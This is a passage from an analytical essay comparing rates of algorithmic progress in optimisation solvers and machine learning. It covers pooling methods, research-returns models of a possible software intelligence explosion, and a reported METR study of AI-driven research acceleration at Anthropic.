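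In machine learning the bias probably runs the other way, because researchers measure progress on popular tasks. Dorner chose the Atari games and simulated bodies for their popularity, which made published results easier to compare. Popular tasks attract attention from the whole field, which Dorner argues makes them somewhat representative, but that attention also speeds up progress. Neglected tasks rarely have enough published results to fit a trend. For example, Dorner attributes the gains from retuning the Atari program Rainbow more to renewed interest in learning from few samples than to new ideas. The language-model tests have a similar problem, since people added many reasoning benchmarks at about the time models learned to reason.

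Both biases occur in both fields. Vendors' tuning inflates the solver rates, and the ImageNet count leaves out AlexNet's own advance. The net direction in each field is therefore a matter of judgement, but for a typical task the solver averages are probably too low and the machine-learning rates too high.

### Grace's six domains

An older survey gives a rough idea of how much the choice of problems can matter. Katja Grace wanted to know how quickly AI might improve once intelligence became a matter of software. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) uses existing records, without rerunning any programs, for SAT solvers, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Where the records mixed better software with faster machines, the report subtracts an estimate of hardware's contribution.

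The SAT data are the most careful part of Grace's report. They are 190,074 timings from the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Grace compared the best times on industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, which gave 189 usable comparisons. After two years the best time was on average 0.65 of the earlier one, a fall of 0.22 log points a year. For randomly generated problems the fall was 0.12 a year on the easier ones and 0.34 on the harder ones. These rates are probably underestimates, because Grace averaged the ratios of new to old time, so a problem that someone solved unusually fast by luck in the first year counts as a slowdown in the second. The report's summary gives improvements of only 5–15% a year, lower than in most of its own tables.

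Grace also reproduces a list of SAT problems that the researcher João Marques-Silva had picked to illustrate fast progress. The time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, or 1.7 log points a year. Faster machines may account for some of that, since it is unclear from the list which hardware was used. This problem, chosen after the fact, improved about eight times as fast as the competition average. Another problem on the list was not solved within 3,000 seconds in any year.

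The other domains are harder to put on the scale:

- Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half. For the engine Stockfish, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, treat 143 points as worth one log point of compute. The other 25 points a year would then be 0.17 log points. Grace quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the processor speed adds 60 points, which gives 0.29.
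- Go programs gained about one stone (a handicap unit) a year for three decades, again with about half from hardware.
- The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind the records rose about ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not separate the causes.
- The physics examples come from a report that argued for funding large simulations. In one of them, models of magnetic materials gained three orders of magnitude from computers between 1970 and 1995 and seven from algorithms.
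- MILP solvers roughly doubled in speed every year. This is Bixby's chained figure for CPLEX, and the direct comparison over the same years gives a doubling only every 32 months.

For machine learning, Grace had only accuracy scores, which showed steeply diminishing gains. Machine learning therefore looked like the slow field in 2013, a year after AlexNet, even though it has some of the highest rates in the table above. The difference comes largely from the measure. Accuracy may rise by only one point, from 90% to 91%, while the compute needed to reach 90% halves. Grace warns that progress that slows down on one measure always speeds up on some other.

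The report's main finding is that better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, algorithms contributed 0.17 to 0.35 log points a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the finding "with low confidence" and notes that nobody has updated the data since 2013. Later solver results roughly agree. On a log scale, the algorithmic gains that Koch and colleagues found for 2001–2020 were 73% of the hardware gain for LPs and 131% for MILPs. Language-model pretraining does not fit, because its algorithmic progress of 0.99 log points a year is nearly three times the hardware rate.

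### Three ways to combine the rates

The simplest method is a weighted average. With rates r₁ to r_n and weights w₁ to w_n that add up to 1,

r_pooled = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_n r_n

In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates into one efficiency rate for a model of whether AI research could speed itself up. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the estimate of how fast running AI gets cheaper, because the model required that rate. That estimate covers few AI models and a short period, so Tadepalli gave one sixth each to three training-side estimates: the language-model trend, the gains that do not depend on scale, and the ImageNet trend.

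1/2 × 1.17 + 1/6 × (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92) = 0.92

Tadepalli then treats the logarithm of the rate as normally distributed around ln(0.92). The standard deviation, 0.40, is the weighted average of the four sources' own standard deviations. This gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02 for the rate.

The range is too narrow because it reflects the uncertainty within each source but not the disagreement between them. One of the four inputs, 0.09, lies far outside it. The inputs also measure different things. The 0.09 covers only gains that remain when compute is held fixed, while the 0.99 for the same decade includes gains that came with scale. Replacing 0.09 with 0.74, the figure for the full reconstruction, would raise the result to 1.03. Equal weights would lower it to 0.79, and averaging the logarithms with Tadepalli's weights would give 0.71. Tadepalli concedes that none of the four measures exactly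 the quantity used in the model.

A reference-class distribution keeps the disagreement. It treats past results as draws from a class and the next case as one more draw. With x = ln(r) for each of n results, mean m and standard deviation s, the forecast for a new case is

x_new = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The same idea works with Tadepalli's inputs. Suppose one picks a source at random according to its weight, then draws a rate from that source's own uncertainty. The median is 0.96, close to Tadepalli's, but the 95% range widens to about 0.07–2.5.

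A reference class ignores the fact that two solver results resemble each other more than either resembles a language-model result. A hierarchical model allows for this. For result j in field i,

x_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

where μ is the average over all fields, a_i is how far field i lies from it, with standard deviation τ, and e_ij is how far one result lies from its field's average, with standard deviation σ. The model's estimate for a field with n results is a compromise:

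B × (field average) + (1 − B) × μ, with B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The more the fields differ, the closer B is to 1 and the less the model pulls each field's estimate from its own average towards the common average.

For illustration only, we can compare two results from each field: 0.110 for LP solvers and 0.196 for MILP solvers in optimisation, and 0.52 for ImageNet and 0.99 for language-model pretraining in machine learning.

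| Method | Central rate | 80% range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, equal weights | 0.45 | – | – |
| Reference class | 0.32 | 0.05–2.0 | One more result |
| Hierarchical model | 0.32 | 0.005–22 | The average rate of a third field |

The two lower rows have the same centre because both average logarithms. In the hierarchical model, σ is 0.43 and τ is 1.08, so B is 0.93. The machine-learning average moves only from 0.72 to 0.68, and the solver average from 0.147 to 0.156.

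### Why two fields are too few

The last range in the table runs from almost no progress to a billionfold gain every year, which is too wide to be useful as a forecast. It is so wide because two fields give little information about τ, the variation between fields. They provide only one difference, here 1.59 on the log scale, and a difference of that size could arise by chance whether fields generally lie close together or far apart. In the example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of field averages runs from 0.50 to 36. At the low end a typical field differs from the centre by a factor of 1.6, and at the high end by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

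Further studies of CPLEX would not narrow the range, because they make the solver average more precise without adding a field. Adding chess as a third field, at 0.22 (the middle of the two conversions above), lowers the upper end from 36 to about 5, though the range still spans a factor of nearly 200. Go, factoring and physics would also help if someone measured their progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed result.

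This matters for anyone using the slower solver record to temper a forecast for AI. The solver data barely change the machine-learning estimate if τ is 1.08, but they lower it to 0.53 if τ is 0.40, which the data also allow. A forecaster can assume a plausible range for τ, as Bayesian statisticians often do when they have few groups, but the answer then comes mostly from that assumption. It is more honest to forecast AI progress from the machine-learning rows alone and keep the solver rows as a warning that rates can stay much lower for decades.

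No published forecast appears to pool solver and machine-learning rates. Erdil and colleagues come nearest, because they apply one model of research to chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT and linear programming. But they estimate separately for each domain how much progress a given amount of research produces. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, draw heavily on that work, but according to Tadepalli their central figure rests on computer vision. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in SAT solvers since the early 2000s beside the eight-month halving time for language models, but only as background. Forecasters have started from the ImageNet halving time and a summary of Grace's results and lengthened them by judgement, without a formula for combining the two.

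## From past rates to forecasts

The simplest forecast assumes that a past rate will continue. At r log points a year, ten more years bring a gain of e^(10r).

| Measurement | Past rate (log points a year) | Gain over ten years | Gain if the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solvers | 0.11 | 3.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| MILP solvers | 0.20 | 7.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Language-model pretraining, fitted trend | 0.99 | 20,000-fold | 140-fold |
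| Language-model pretraining, retrained and extrapolated | 0.74 | 1,600-fold | 40-fold |
| The part of that gain that does not depend on scale | 0.09 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |

Halving the rate of progress reduces the forecast gain to its square root. Someone planning around LP solvers would hardly notice the difference, but the language-model forecast shrinks by a factor of 140. The past rate is itself uncertain by more than a factor of two. The interval that Ho and colleagues give for their fitted trend implies a ten-year gain of between about 340-fold and 100 million-fold. Even for a single year, the analyst who forecast a 20-fold fall in catch-up compute gave an interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

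The last row would apply if training budgets stopped growing and Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains depended on scale. Language models would then improve more slowly than LP solvers did.

The average of several forecasts also depends on whether one averages the gains or the rates. Suppose a forecaster thinks the full rate and half the rate are equally likely. Averaging the two gains gives about 10,000-fold, whereas averaging the two rates gives a 1,700-fold gain. The first figure comes almost entirely from the full-rate case, so forecasts over long periods are easier to interpret in log points.

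### Research effort as the driver

Extrapolating by date leaves out the people who do the work. If a field improved quickly because its workforce doubled every year, its progress should slow when hiring does. Economists describe this with a formula that Tadepalli applies to AI:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of efficiency and g_A is its growth rate in log points a year. R is the research input, for example the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate only 1.41-fold. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only 71% of their former growth rate once efficiency has doubled. (Tadepalli's version has a further constant, because A there is a general level of technology. Letting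 A stand for efficiency itself removes it.)

Taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

Over time, ln R rises at the rate g_R, the growth rate of research input, and ln A rises at the rate g_A. So ln g_A changes at the rate λg_R − βg_A. Steady growth means that this change is zero, which gives

g_A / g_R = λ / β

This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Neither λ nor β is easy to measure, but under steady growth a forecaster needs only the two growth rates. Tadepalli divides the pooled efficiency rate of 0.92 by a research growth rate of 0.86:

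0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

The next table applies the formula to the coming decade, starting from an efficiency rate of 0.92 and keeping the returns at 1.07.

| Growth of research staff | Staff after ten years | Efficiency gain if λ = 1 | Efficiency gain if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 a year, as before | 5,400 times as many | 9,900-fold | 9,900-fold |
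| 0.43 a year | 74 times as many | 210-fold | 390-fold |
| None | The same | 11-fold | 35-fold |

A laboratory with 2,000 researchers would need about 11 million to stay in the first row. No company will hire that many people, so anyone who extrapolates the past rate for a decade implicitly assumes that AI systems will do most of the research.

### What counts as research

The figure of 0.86 for yearly growth in research input comes from headcounts. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 0.85 log points a year since late 2022, and staff at AI laboratories generally by about 0.88. Other measures of research input can give very different returns. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points, which would put the returns at 4.4. If the compute that laboratories use for experiments is also counted, with a weight of two-thirds, research input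 grows by 1.15 log points a year and the returns fall to 0.80.

The periods also differ. The staff figures start in late 2022. Half the weight in the efficiency rate comes from prices between April 2024 and November 2025, and the other half covers roughly a decade from 2012. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch.

For comparison, Tadepalli lists other researchers' estimates of returns for single fields. The two by Ho and Whitfill come from their 2025 article *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

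| Field | Estimate by | Returns to research | Range | Efficiency gain per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8-fold |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.3-fold |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4-fold |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7-fold |
| Running AI models, pooled rate | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.1-fold |

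The ranges overlap so much that the fields could easily rank in a different order. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and it has the same problems as the fitted pretraining trend it is based on.

Erdil and colleagues also applied the formula to SAT and LP solvers. The solver rates of the last twenty years give only a threshold, because they come without figures for research effort. Returns exceeded 1 for MILP solvers if research effort grew by less than 22% a year, and for LP solvers if it grew by less than 12%. A field can therefore improve slowly and still have high returns if few new people join it.

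### Whether AI research could speed itself up

The value of 1 matters because AI may come to do the research. If AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would double the amount of research, since the same chips would do twice the work. Progress would then accelerate if a doubling of research yielded more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slow down if it yielded less.

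How quickly progress speeds up or slows down depends on how far the returns are from 1. Suppose λ = 1 and the starting rate is 0.92 a year. If returns are 0.83, as estimated for chess, the rate of progress would halve in about five years. It would double in about eight years if returns are 1.07, in two to three years if they are 1.26, and in a little over one year if they are 1.89. So even if returns are above 1, the acceleration could be too slow to notice for some time.

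That calculation assumes AI can do every research task. In October 2026 Tadepalli published a model without this assumption, to find out when progress would keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Others call this a software intelligence explosion. In the model, research consists of many tasks, AI can do a growing share of them, and the tasks complement each other, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. An explosion needs two things:

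- Efficiency must improve fast enough. AI that can do more tasks but isn't cheaper to run only spreads the same chips over more work. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the laboratory employs 1,000 people, total research can never exceed the work of 2,000.
- The share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink fast enough. If that share is half, the model caps research at 5.9 times what the humans could do alone, however cheap AI becomes. If it is a tenth, the cap is about 370 times.

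The first condition is the 1.07 calculated above. For the second, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. They have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. To turn longer tasks into a share of research, the model needs to know how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. The estimate, 1.31, implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The returns on capability are then

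(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 0.39 reflects how hard it is to replace one task with another. This is well above 1, but the figure of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers it to 0.52.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

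Of the draws from the distributions Tadepalli chose, 49% lead to an explosion. Tadepalli cautions against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data on past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability.

The caution is justified because the result depends heavily on how the four estimates are averaged. With the pooled rate of 0.92, the efficiency condition alone holds in 56% of draws. Other defensible ways of combining the estimates gave rates from 0.71 to 1.03, which would put that share between about a third and two-thirds.

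The model also leaves out some routes to faster progress. If AI became better than the best humans at choosing what to work on, that would enter the model only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Tadepalli assumes that at every level of technology some share of tasks can be done only by humans, so the model does not cover fully automated research.

### Experiments as a possible limit

The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is the compute that researchers need for experiments. The model includes compute only for running AI researchers. But testing a better training method requires training models, so AI researchers with no spare chips could not test their ideas for one.

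How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far laboratories shift from one input to another when relative prices change by 1%. An elasticity of zero means research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions. Tadepalli reports two conflicting estimates from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labour can readily replace compute. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero.

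The second measure differs because the largest models keep growing. If a laboratory's compute and the size of a frontier training run both grow tenfold, the laboratory can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before.

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as much research labour but no more compute, and both inputs have equal weight. Research output rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, 3.2-fold if it is 1, a common middle assumption, and not at all if it is zero.

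The right estimate depends on how often researchers need to test ideas at full scale. Small experiments could have revealed the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but not the error in the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

### Trends that broke

All of these forecasts assume that the measured rate is stable, but progress in LP has been uneven. Bixby recalls that in the mid-1980s people believed LP software had progressed about as far as it could. The 1990s then brought some of the fastest gains in the record. After 2004 the gains almost stopped, and Bixby still saw little progress in 2017, though LP solvers have since improved again on large models and graphics chips. A forecaster would have expected too little progress before the 1990s and too much after 2004.

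The MILP trend held up better. Bixby's chained comparison gives 0.642 log points a year for 1991–2007, and extrapolating that rate gives a 170-fold gain over the next eight years. His figures for six successive releases of Gurobi, from 2009 to 2017, multiply to about 43, or 0.47 log points a year, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of four. Progress did not slow steadily, since the gains per release ranged from 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold and the largest came at the end. Both series are the vendors' own and chain one release to the next, which tends to give high figures.

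For AI, the evidence points to faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fits eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It fits each curve to the earlier data, checks the curve's predictions for the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats the procedure. This is a better test than checking how well a curve fits data it has already used, because it resembles what a forecaster has to do.

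On three of the four measures, progress sped up. Two straight lines described the data best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for the others, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well, so the data do not determine the rate of growth. This is a problem for long forecasts, because curves that are close over six months differ greatly over five years.

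WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions laboratories train for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may be less general than it looks.

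Estimates of the size of the speed-up also vary. Epoch AI finds a 90% speed-up on its own index, but one of only 40%, in October 2024, on METR's time horizon. Some of the change may not be algorithmic, since laboratories began to use more compute for each answer in the same months. Lewis's objection about benchmarks that changed along with the models applies here too.

### METR's study of Anthropic

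The most direct evidence of a recent break comes from METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, carried out between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic provided data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the passages Zvi quotes, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes the report as finding as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would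 not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

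The doubling is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. For a forecast of the whole field, 1.4 may be more relevant. METR itself names two other limits, according to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

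Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

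Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. They would not easily have noticed their error from public data, because the acceleration is clearest when the trend includes unreleased models.

### From faster progress to faster research

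Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the study and saw only the redacted public version of the report.

Capabilities depend on effective compute, which grows through both bigger training runs and better methods. If only the methods sped up, they must account for the whole acceleration. In the Rosetta Stone figures, training compute grew by about 1.50 log points a year and methods added 1.77, for a total of 3.27. If the total doubled to 6.54 while compute grew as before, methods would have to add 5.04, or 2.8 times their old rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

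A rate of 5.04 would mean a 150-fold gain in efficiency every year. That seems implausibly high, and it may mean that extra compute now increases capability more than it did for the older models used in the estimate.

To estimate how much labour it takes to speed up progress in methods, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that output rises with the square root of each. A 2- to 3-fold speedup with the same compute then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

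This assumption lies between the two results of Whitfill and Wu. Speeding up progress in methods 2.5-fold takes 6.3 times the labour on Cotra's assumption and about 4.5 times with an elasticity of 2.58, while with an elasticity of zero no amount of extra labour is enough. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, research at Anthropic does not need labour and compute in strictly fixed proportions, unless the company also found a way to run many more experiments. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

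Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up agrees well with informal surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated a 12-fold speed-up. This agreement adds little support for the tenfold figure. According to Infobae, METR considers the surveys very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly in a chat channel and speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company as much.

A labour speed-up of this size would change the returns calculation. Tadepalli could measure research input by counting people because AI did only a small share of the work in the period covered. If AI multiplied research labour tenfold within a year, it would add 2.3 log points to that year's labour growth of 0.86. Dividing the faster efficiency growth by staff growth alone would then make the returns look far higher than they are.

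Forecasters disagree about how to extend the acceleration. If the pace doubled once and stays there, two years will bring the progress that used to take four. If faster progress instead keeps speeding up later progress, Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation. That extrapolation is based on a single measured change in pace, at one company, on tasks with clear answers.

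Progress on real work may follow a different trend from progress on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of internal task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas actual research is messier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so the finding does not contradict it, but it does weaken forecasts that apply the same trend to messier work. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend, as the Dota result showed.
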